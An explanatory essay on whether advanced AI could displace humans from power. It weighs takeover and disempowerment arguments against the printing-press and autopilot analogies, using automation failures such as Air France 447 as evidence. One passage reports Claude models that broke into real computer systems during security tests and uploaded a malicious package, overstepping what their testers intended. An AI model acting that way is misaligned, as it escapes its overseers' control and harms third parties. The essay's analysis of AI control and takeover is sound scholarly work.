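# Would advanced AI displace humans from power? The comparisons with printing, autopilots and the brains that genes built

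## What it means to be at the top of the power structure

Philosophers, AI researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about who would control governments, economies and armies once advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the thinking better than people. Some expect AI to remain a tool that humans control. Others expect it to end up in charge, either by seizing control or because people gradually give it control.

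Much of the disagreement shows up in one hypothetical case, where the question is whether a prime minister is still in charge. Her AI advisers are better than she is at every part of her job, including reading intelligence, drafting laws, bargaining with other countries and sensing what voters will tolerate. She signs whatever they recommend, because each time she has departed from their advice the results have been worse. She still has every power the constitution gave her predecessors.

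According to PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO reveals dramatic cost reductions at Federal Reserve conference*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the conference in July 2025 what would happen if a future ChatGPT became so capable that the US president could do no better than follow its recommendations, but couldn't really understand them. He compared this with chess, where a human and a computer together at first beat the computer alone, but eventually the human had nothing to add.

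As of December 2026, no leader is in that position. AI systems carry out long software and research tasks with little supervision, and politicians consult them, but people still hold the offices and sign the orders. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI development itself might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

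### Formal and effective control

Power is the ability to determine what happens, against the wishes of others if necessary, and it includes control over which questions get decided at all. If a prime minister's advisers choose which ten questions reach her desk each morning, she can have the last word on all ten and still determine little of what happens.

A person at the top of a power structure is a principal, someone who hands tasks to agents. An agent acts on her behalf but may have different aims or knowledge, as civil servants, lawyers and generals may. A tool has no aims of its own and does nothing until someone uses it. Much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI will be an agent or a tool.

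A real president has already used AI in a way that looks like tool use. In October 2026, Lee Jae Myung of South Korea posted answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, under the heading "I asked Gemini" to defend his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that went against him. One of them accused Lee of getting a biased answer with a biased question, and another asked why the country should not just replace the president with Gemini. Lee replied that he already knew the answer and had cited the chatbot to show that his critics had basic facts wrong. His office added that he had checked facts about laws and had not asked how to govern. If that is right, Lee had already decided (he had been calling for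 the agency heads to attend since January), and anyone could check the chatbot's answer against the statute.

Tools can still harm leaders by making them worse at using their power, even if they stay in control. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the apparent authority of objective analysis.

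The usual worry about agents is alignment, the match between what an agent pursues and what its principal wants. But a principal can have well-aligned agents without being in control. If a prime minister's advisers want exactly what she wants, she gets her way. So does a small child with devoted parents, even though the parents run the household.

It helps to distinguish formal control, which is the right to decide, from effective control, which is the ability to understand, change and stop what one's agents do. One of the guardrails that Burnham's government wants other countries to agree on covers both alignment (AI should do what people want) and effective control ("we can tell when it is going wrong and step in").

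Titles are a poor guide to either kind of control. Albania has given an AI system called Diella the rank of minister and has been transferring responsibilities for public procurement to it. A consultant quoted in Public Finance's *Machinery of government* calls the promotion partly a political statement about corruption, and describes Diella as decision support for humans, who still make the final decisions. The imagined prime minister is closer to the reverse case, because she has the title and the right to decide but may not control the substance of the decisions.

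The leader can refuse to sign or ask for another option, but she cannot follow the reasoning behind what she is asked to sign. That alone does little to show that she has lost power, since no prime minister has ever been able to check an epidemiologist's model line by line. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the delegate, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A leader who distrusts one epidemiologist can ask a second, and some people in parliament, the courts and the press can follow the dispute between them.

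The imagined case is hard because the AI is better at every part of the prime minister's job, including choosing between advisers and noticing when they have gone wrong. Refusing to use AI would also be a disadvantage, since a president without a dedicated AI model would fall behind chief executives and even his or her own subordinates, according to an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security. A veto that the prime minister never uses still matters, but only if it would work and somebody could tell when she should use it.

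An interviewer asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how one would know whether a president with an AI assistant was in control or merely endorsing its conclusions. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, answered that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and that the more important the decisions, the more the leader needs to be part of a network that holds power to account. This makes the test depend on the institutions around the leader rather than on the leader's own mind, which seems right. But it requires leaders to disclose how they use AI, and they may not. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI but declined to say how. The test also requires overseers who can follow the AI's reasoning when the leader cannot, because if nobody can follow it, a network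 of people has the same problem as one person.

### Beneficiary, aim-setter and decider

The word "top" conflates three roles. The beneficiary is the party whose interests an arrangement serves. The aim-setter chooses what to pursue, and the decider makes the choices involved in pursuing that aim.

One party can hold the first role without the others. Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandson's education and dies. The grandson benefits, the grandmother set the aim, and a trustee decides which shares to sell and which fees to pay. It would be odd to insist that one of them must be at the top of the trust. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) borrows another example from Amy Allen. An honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the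 players but does not disempower them.

In the prime minister's country, the public might benefit, she and her voters might set the aims, and the AI might make the decisions. Many people would accept that arrangement. Whether it leaves humans in charge depends on how much setting the aims matters once the AI makes all the decisions.

Being at the top of the power structure counts for a great deal under one recent definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It separates the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" the entity uses to achieve it. A prime minister who asks for shorter hospital waits and reliably gets them meets this definition, even if she has no idea how the AI shortened them.

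The same paper adds that goals come in hierarchies, so one has to ask who is in control and at what level. The prime minister's goal of "shorter hospital waits" leaves open whether to raise taxes, close small hospitals, recruit nurses abroad or ration operations. Each of these is a goal in its own right, and somebody has to set it. If the AI sets them all, the prime minister sets little more than a slogan. Whether something counts as an aim or a decision depends on the level of detail, so a party that controls enough of the detail also controls much of the aim.

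The other condition is that the entity must be able to change its goals. The dead grandmother doesn't meet it, because her wishes still govern the trust but she cannot revise them when the grandson turns out to hate school. A generation of humans that set the goals of its AI systems once and could not change them afterwards would be in much the same position.

### Who loses power, and to whom

Humanity as a whole losing control to AI is very different from some humans losing it to other humans who own AI. In the prime minister's case, her AI advisers might serve aims that no human chose, or they might quietly serve the company that built them. In the second case, voters would have lost their say even though humans were still at the top.

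AI can shift power from some humans to others without any exotic technology. At the US Defense Department's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse video, 20 people with AI now do work that used to take 2,000, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A government that needs 2,000 analysts depends on them to go along with what it is doing, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. Cutting the number to 20 leaves far fewer people who might do either.

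Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. If AI always remains a perfect tool, humanity as a whole loses no power to it, but most individual people could still lose nearly all their influence. Humans could also lose control without anyone gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts get worse at establishing what happened, but the AI systems that produced the fakes do not gain control of anything.

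Power also comes in degrees, and Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that loose talk of AI domination overlooks this. An elected government is mostly in power in its country, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. An AI system "in power" could resemble either government or have far more power than both, and how it used its power would matter as much as the amount it had.

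Finally, a loss of power can be relative or absolute, a distinction Chin and colleagues cite from work by Jan Kulveit and others. Humans lose power relative to AI when their share of decision-making shrinks and AI's grows. They lose it in absolute terms when they can no longer do what they once could. If the prime minister's country grows ten times richer under AI management, she may be able to build more hospitals than any of her predecessors while deciding a smaller share of what the country does.

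### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

Bales defines the central terms most carefully. He defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and so disempowering humanity. In other words, AI systems take control against human wishes, by force, fraud or sabotage. He sets aside two other routes to disempowerment: a group of humans could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or AI could make the world too complex for people to steer.

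He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life day to day, with food, shelter, company and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Rule by a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be shaping events, so the term applies only to the question about humanity and AI. It is also the form most at issue in the prime minister's case, because humans could have no real part in deciding where the country goes even if her citizens live very well and have agreed to the arrangement.

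Bales then argues that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI gained it. To assume that one party's gain is always another's loss is to confuse two senses of "power". Power *over* someone comes at that person's expense, at least when it is illegitimate, but power *to* do things need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do more, and the patients gain too. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal, so they don't directly show that humans would lose power.

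Bales sets out the further premises that would close the gap. AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them interfering. That requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the systems are strong enough to dominate people but still have something to gain or fear from them. The case is simplest if force works better than trade, and he points out that war harms even the winner. Alternatively, AI systems might take the resources that people need, which requires no Goldilocks zone. This possibility, like most of the radical outcomes, depends heavily on whether the systems have goals of such enormous scope that more money or energy is always better. Bales finds the existing arguments for these premises speculative and calls the matter unsettled. Leonard Dung is much more confident, concluding in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that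 AI will disempower humanity by 2100.

Neither takeover nor disempowerment implies extinction. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society here, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way in which humans have no say. Humanity would lose a vast amount of power relative to AI, but perhaps none in absolute terms. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and accept that people could survive and prosper materially after losing any real influence over civilisation's direction.

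Losing control and dying out are still connected. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect it, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. But extinction could come long after the loss of control. In a post that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the AI researcher David Dalrymple put an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological dependence, one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away. These are one man's guesses, but they make sense only if the two are different events.

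### The main answers

People who compare AI to the printing press expect it only to shift power from some humans to others. People who compare it to an autopilot accept that AI may make nearly all the decisions, but think humans will still choose the destination. On a broader version of that view, brains are now building AI to steer for them, just as genes built brains to steer for genes. Defenders of the second-species argument reply that humans rule other animals through intelligence, so something more intelligent could come to rule humans. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.

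## The view that AI is like the printing press

Writing, print, markets and government offices all let people use knowledge that other people hold. A baker who looks up the price of wheat, for example, learns something about distant harvests without meeting a farmer. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the large models behind today's chatbots and image generators in the same group. They think it is a mistake to treat these models as intelligent agents, or as agents in the making. If they are right, asking whether AI will displace humans from power is like asking the same about the printing press, which changed who held power in Europe without holding any itself.

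### Large models as a way of using other people's knowledge

A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know, as writing, print and internet search did. A social technology coordinates large numbers of people by reducing what they know and want to something simple enough to act on. Markets do this with prices, democracies with election results and bureaucracies with categories and statistics. On this view, large models are both. They give people access to a vast body of text and pictures made by other people, and they rearrange it on request, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

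Shalizi, one of the four authors, makes the technical case more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A language model is a probability model of sequences of symbols, fitted to a huge collection of text so that it gives high probability to the sequences people wrote. A prompt selects which part of that distribution to sample from. The model treats many different-looking contexts as similar, which is why it can give a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before. Telling it to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi denies that such models have goals even in the way a thermostat has one.

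Shalizi thinks language models offer "intellect" in the historian Jacques Barzun's sense, meaning intelligence that people have stored up in shared forms such as the alphabet, rather than the live intelligence that invents new forms. He considers the fear that language models will grow into uncontrollable minds about as sensible as nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle perceive a changing world, revise its picture of that world and set itself new goals, as human brains do. They deny that large models do this, or that more data and computing power would make them do it. They also think the comparison with print makes the technology look more consequential, because print, markets and bureaucracies helped to remake whole societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In their view, so many people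 mistake large models for agents because people find large impersonal systems hard to think about and turn them into characters. They see chatbots as following earlier characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell says the usual debate between forecasters of imminent superintelligence and defenders of "AI as normal technology" is about how fast AI will have effects and whether it will have an agenda of its own. He is more interested in how AI will reshape existing institutions.

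Farrell and Shalizi take up that question in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Their central idea is coarse-graining. A coarse-graining is a description that keeps a few features of something complicated and leaves out the rest. Census categories and inflation figures are examples. Nobody could run a large society without them, but whatever they leave out matters to somebody, so they tend to create winners and losers.

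Their best example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could buy good grain without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. The grades also let the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to qualify it for a better grade. The farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, but they had trouble explaining how because the technical standard hid the trick. The grading system had shifted power from the farmers to the elevator owners.

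Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to have similar effects inside governments. A model that summarises a mass of public comments will pick out the common complaints and tend to miss the one letter that describes a new problem, because its makers tuned it to do well on average. Senior officials in China judge provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, which the provincial officials manipulate. If their superiors switch to AI-written reports, the provincial officials can doctor the documents that the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear and proponents hope.

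They also describe an effect the other view can have. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of expert staff would harm national security. The person said it was a non-issue because artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, would arrive in 2026, and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs then anyway. A belief about AI agents can therefore shift power among humans whether or not it is true.

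### What printing did to power

Economic historians have measured some of the effects of the press. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first one in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Within fifty years the price of books had fallen by two-thirds and printers had set up presses in 205 European cities. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared those cities with similar ones that had no press by 1500. Its headline figure is that the printing cities grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600. In one of the paper's main regressions, which controls for a city's size, location, university and political institutions, having a press is associated with an extra 0.19 log points of growth over the century, or about 21 per cent. The same cities had grown no faster than others in the previous century.

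Printers might have chosen cities that were about to boom. To address this, Dittmar used cities' distance from Mainz. The technique for casting metal type was a trade secret, and most of the early printers had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, so printing spread outwards from Mainz. Distance from Mainz therefore affected a city's chance of getting a press, but had no significant link with its earlier growth. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption that distance explains, the estimated effect rose to 0.58 log points, or 78 per cent. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.15 log points. But he found no significant effect using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, which is some reassurance that the result is particular to Mainz.

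Most of the gain was in ports. Their gain was very large, though the sample includes only 16 ports with presses. Other cities got a small benefit that could easily be chance. This fits Dittmar's explanation. Printers produced hundreds of manuals on commercial arithmetic, bookkeeping and business practice, which were most valuable to merchants who traded over long distances. Books were also expensive to move. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so there was an advantage to living where the press was.

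City growth measures prosperity, and power only indirectly, but it suggests who was rising: the merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors and teachers who bought most of the books. A few people rose from much further down, such as Thomas Platter, who wandered across Europe penniless, began his formal schooling at 18, made rope in Zurich to pay for his reading and became a professor and printer. Dittmar has evidence that presses in one city did not hold back growth in others, so his figures do not show a loser.

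The Catholic Church was the clearest loser from the printing press. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, applied the Mainz method to the Reformation and found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Rubin (2012) put the difference at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. He takes the decline to suggest that the press mattered most while the Reformation was first spreading, and that politics and other factors mattered more to whether it lasted.

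The method is easier to trust for growth than for religion. Mainz lies in the same German lands where the Reformation began, so being near Mainz could have affected religion for reasons unrelated to printing. Rubin does find that the press had an effect, alongside a separate geographical pattern. He also warns that if the press encouraged both growth and Protestantism, a study of either one may attribute to it some effects of the other.

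The Church was one of the biggest early customers of the press. It ordered indulgences, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Between 1517 and 1520, Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. City councils and princes used reformist preachers to strengthen their position against the Church. In the northern trading cities, much of the support for reform came from townsmen who were rich but had little political power, and some council members wanted Church property. The peasants who rose up across Germany between 1524 and 1526 did less well, and Luther rejected their grievances.

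Printing also helped spread the religious divisions that led to war. Dittmar thinks these wars may have cancelled out some of printing's economic benefits, since fighting emptied several flourishing German printing cities in the seventeenth century. What the presses produced depended partly on who owned them and how many rivals they had. Dittmar and Seabold treat printers' deaths as chance events that changed the level of competition, and find that competition predicts what printers produced. They also find that cities where printers produced more Protestant material changed their institutions more.

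The Ottoman Empire adopted gunpowder weapons quickly, but its rulers did not officially approve printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until the 1720s. They must have known about printing long before then, because Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, explain the difference by what each technology did for the sultan. Guns helped him collect taxes, but printing threatened the religious authorities, who passed on knowledge face to face and whose support persuaded people that he had a right to their taxes.

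Coşgel and colleagues put this into a small model. In it, θ is how productively society uses a technology, with 1 meaning that nobody uses the new one and θ* meaning its most productive use. Output is S₀θ, and the ruler collects a share β₀e^(γθ) of it, so his revenue is β₀S₀θe^(γθ), where γ measures how the technology affects his legitimacy. If γ is above −1/θ*, he collects the most by allowing every use. If it is below −1, he collects the most by banning the technology, and in between he allows some uses and forbids others. For example, if free printing would double output and γ is −1.2, allowing it would reduce the sultan's revenue by about 40 per cent.

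European kings had different incentives. The Church had become a weaker source of legitimacy for them well before Gutenberg, universities were already producing books outside its control, and printers who met hostility could move to a neighboring state.

This theory is matched to a historical case that historians dispute, and it has no statistical estimate to support it. The best-known evidence is a decree of 1485 in which Sultan Bayezid II supposedly banned printing in Arabic script, but Coşgel and colleagues say nobody has established that it is genuine. They rely more on the wording of the later permission, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the ban as a rumour that started in early modern Europe and that twentieth-century historians turned into accepted fact. If she is right,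 the Ottoman delay is weak evidence of how rulers protect themselves. In Coşgel and colleagues' account, the sultan and the religious authorities kept their power by depriving potential readers of printed books.

So a technology with no aims of its own can badly weaken one of the world's most powerful institutions, even after that institution has welcomed it. This is a serious point in favour of the printing comparison, and it counts against the idea that a mere tool leaves today's power-holders safe. But we cannot tell from this history whether AI is the same kind of technology.

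### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the comparison between AI and the printing press. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, and that AI can do both. The press also could not decide which books were worth printing. He concludes that AI is an agent, not a tool. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

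Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. A company newsletter, Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, gives a more specific reply using one of Harari's own examples. In his book *Nexus*, Harari describes how the press spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual for witch-hunters, and so helped to turn a fringe fear into a persecution that killed tens of thousands of people. The newsletter argues that people made the decisions throughout. They wrote the manual, bought the sensational pamphlets, printed official forms with blank spaces for the names of the accused, and found the panic useful. In the same way, a recommendation algorithm feeds someone outrage because a company chose to maximise viewing time, which it sells to advertisers. On this view, calling the algorithm an agent excuses the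 company from responsibility.

The reply is right about the witch hunts but weaker about AI, because it depends on a person having been involved at every step between the manual and the execution. The author could have written something else, the printer could have turned the job down, and the magistrate could have thrown out the case. AI systems can now do the author's work and much of the clerk's. A company that tells a system to keep people watching has chosen the goal, but it may not have chosen the means or even know what they are. As with the prime minister who asks only for shorter hospital waits, whoever chooses the means may decide most of what happens.

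Harari's argument also has a gap. His examples show that AI can do work that only agents used to do, which is enough to set it apart from a printing press, but they don't show that it has aims nobody gave it. A system could write a holy book without wanting followers, just as lawyers make decisions for their clients without trying to take their property.

### The AI agents of 2026

Farrell and colleagues were writing about the models of early 2025, and their view is harder to defend for the models of late 2026. The most doubtful claim is that large models only pass on what people already know. Shalizi's contrast between stored intellect and creative intelligence comes close to saying this. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is more careful, but says that such models do worse with "anything genuinely novel".

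Mathematics is a good place to check, because a proof is either valid or not and experts know which problems were open. One such problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis that no method could bring the exponent below 2. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponent to 1.9992. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

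The improvement is tiny, but it makes the hypothesis false. Textbooks had repeated the hypothesis, so a system that only reproduced what people had written would have repeated it too.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The proofs show that nobody can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix, with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

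A defender of the printing view could answer that these proofs recombine techniques that people invented, and that Farrell and colleagues always said models reorganise information in new ways. That is true, but the mathematicians who had tried and failed for more than four decades had the same techniques in their libraries. A card catalogue can lead a reader to the right books, but the reader still has to find the proof. If recombining other people's ideas into a theorem that none of them could prove counts as passing on what they knew, then most human mathematics does too, and the distinction no longer separates machines from people.

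AI companies have also added to the training that Shalizi describes. Besides fitting models to text, they now reward them for correct answers, which pushes the models away from what people typically write and towards what works. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that makers can deliberately train a model to depart from its source text, and he calls the possibilities huge.

The weaker claim about novelty may hold up better outside mathematics. A model can use a proof checker to find its errors. Officials have no comparable check when they weigh immediate help for the unemployed against a long-term boost to the economy, which is one of the conflicts between goals that Farrell and Shalizi discuss. They argue that optimisation cannot settle such choices, because people do not agree on what to optimise. The proofs of 2026 do not affect that argument. They are also little evidence of whether a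 model handling benefit claims will identify a case that fits none of the usual patterns.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that language models increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason. Yet *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence, running on an Anthropic model, found a proof of a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. Results in everyday research work are less even. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs,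 but in only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

The thesis about power among humans doesn't depend on models being unoriginal, and it still looks sound after the events of 2026. Farrell and colleagues expect influence to move towards those who can fully deploy the models, and away from the people who supply the data and the people the models are used on. Original models could make this worse. Printing made books cheaper and spread knowledge across Europe. By contrast, on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on cryptography that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding the methods. They have good reasons to do so, but a few people now hold powerful knowledge that was in no library, and they can choose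 not to share it.

The lessons about institutions also apply to AI. Editors, peer review and libel law developed around print, and deposit insurance around banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside each industry had to fight for these institutions and then keep revising them.

Unlike a printing press, an AI system does not always stay where its owner puts it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,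 but found no attempt at concealment.

Whatever goes on inside such a model, the testers were like a principal whose agent had gone further than the principal intended. Printers never had that problem with a press. But the testers set the task, just as people chose which results to publish and which codes to keep quiet about.

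## The view that AI is like an autopilot

When an autopilot is flying an airliner, the pilot still decides where the aircraft goes. People who compare AI to an autopilot expect the same division of labour when machines do most of the work of running a company or a country. They concede more independence to AI than people who compare it to printing do, because an autopilot acts by itself for hours at a time.

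### How an autopilot works

An autopilot compares a measurement with a target that a person has set, and acts to close the gap. Suppose a pilot selects an altitude of 35,000 feet while the aircraft is at 34,800. A simple altitude hold might set the climb rate, in feet per minute, at five times the gap in feet, so a gap of 200 feet gives a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. After six seconds the gap has halved, so the autopilot halves the climb rate. If it adjusted the rate only once every six seconds, the gap would shrink to about 6 feet after half a minute. Real autopilots correct the rate many times a second, which gives a smoother approach.

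Under this rule, an aircraft in air that is sinking at 100 feet per minute would settle 20 feet too low, because a 20-foot gap produces just enough climb to cancel the sinking. Designers therefore add a second correction that keeps growing as long as any gap remains.

An autopilot can hold an altitude more steadily than a person can, but it has no way to evaluate whether that altitude is sensible. If it is set to 35,000 feet and the altimeter reads 200 feet too low, it will hold the plane at 35,200 feet just as precisely.

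People also choose the direction in which an autopilot flies. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, describes a routine example from Air France flight 447. The airline had decided that the plane should fly from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On the way, the crew saw echoes on the weather radar and selected a heading about 12 degrees to the left of their route, and the autopilot flew it.

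### The human at the helm

On this view, skill at carrying out a task gives no authority over its purpose. An interpreter may speak far better French than the ambassador, but she doesn't decide what the ambassador proposes. A better autopilot holds the selected altitude more closely, but the pilot still selects it. If the same is true of AI, we can't infer who will set the goals from evidence that AI beats people at mathematics or medicine.

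Margaryan calls this view the "human-at-the-helm thesis" and contrasts it with treating AI as a competitor or a collaborator. In her view, a person uses AI to reach an outcome that comes from that person's own purposes. She says an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. She dislikes talk of "collaboration" because it treats people and machines as equals.

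Margaryan is right that greater skill doesn't give an AI the right to choose the destination. But a right to choose is formal control, and part of her thesis is a recommendation that AI should stay under human control. Neither shows whether the people in charge could still change course in practice. Margaryan herself warns against becoming too dependent on these tools. She notes that in 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work, but that even he admitted people might end up in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

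### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens to the people who supervise automated factories and cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable. But they still leave the operators to do the tasks that the designers could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

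Taking over from an automated system is hard. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the knowledge needed to work out what has gone wrong. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge, and she needs more skill than normal because something has usually gone wrong by then.

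Watching the machine is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if ice builds up on the wings, an altitude hold may keep the aircraft level until it can no longer compensate, so the pilot has to take over when the problem is at its worst.

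Her most serious point is that engineers install the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is deciding well. She calls this an "impossible task". She also reports a concern that later generations would lack the skills of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had been manual operators.

### Air France 447

Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measured Air France 447's airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, in turbulence.

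The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet, and then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. By then the original fault was clearing up, and the left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

Then the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalling, because the computers reject the data the warning depends on when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which is necessary to recover from a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

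The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. The pilots could not control the aircraft even though they had full authority over it and, the BEA also found, its control surfaces moved as they directed throughout the flight.

Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so they may never have had the skills they needed. The accident is therefore not clear evidence that automation wears skills away, and is closer to Bainbridge's point about later generations. The BEA also criticised the safety procedures' assumption that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then identify the fault. This crew could not steady the aircraft, which made it impossible to identify the fault.

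### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation kept acting against the crew, rather than handing over to them as it did on Air France 447. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which affected how the plane handled at steep angles to the airflow. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which worked only when the autopilot was off. If the single sensor it relied on showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

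On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with an electric switch. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could start again. He countered it more than 20 times in just over five minutes, then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

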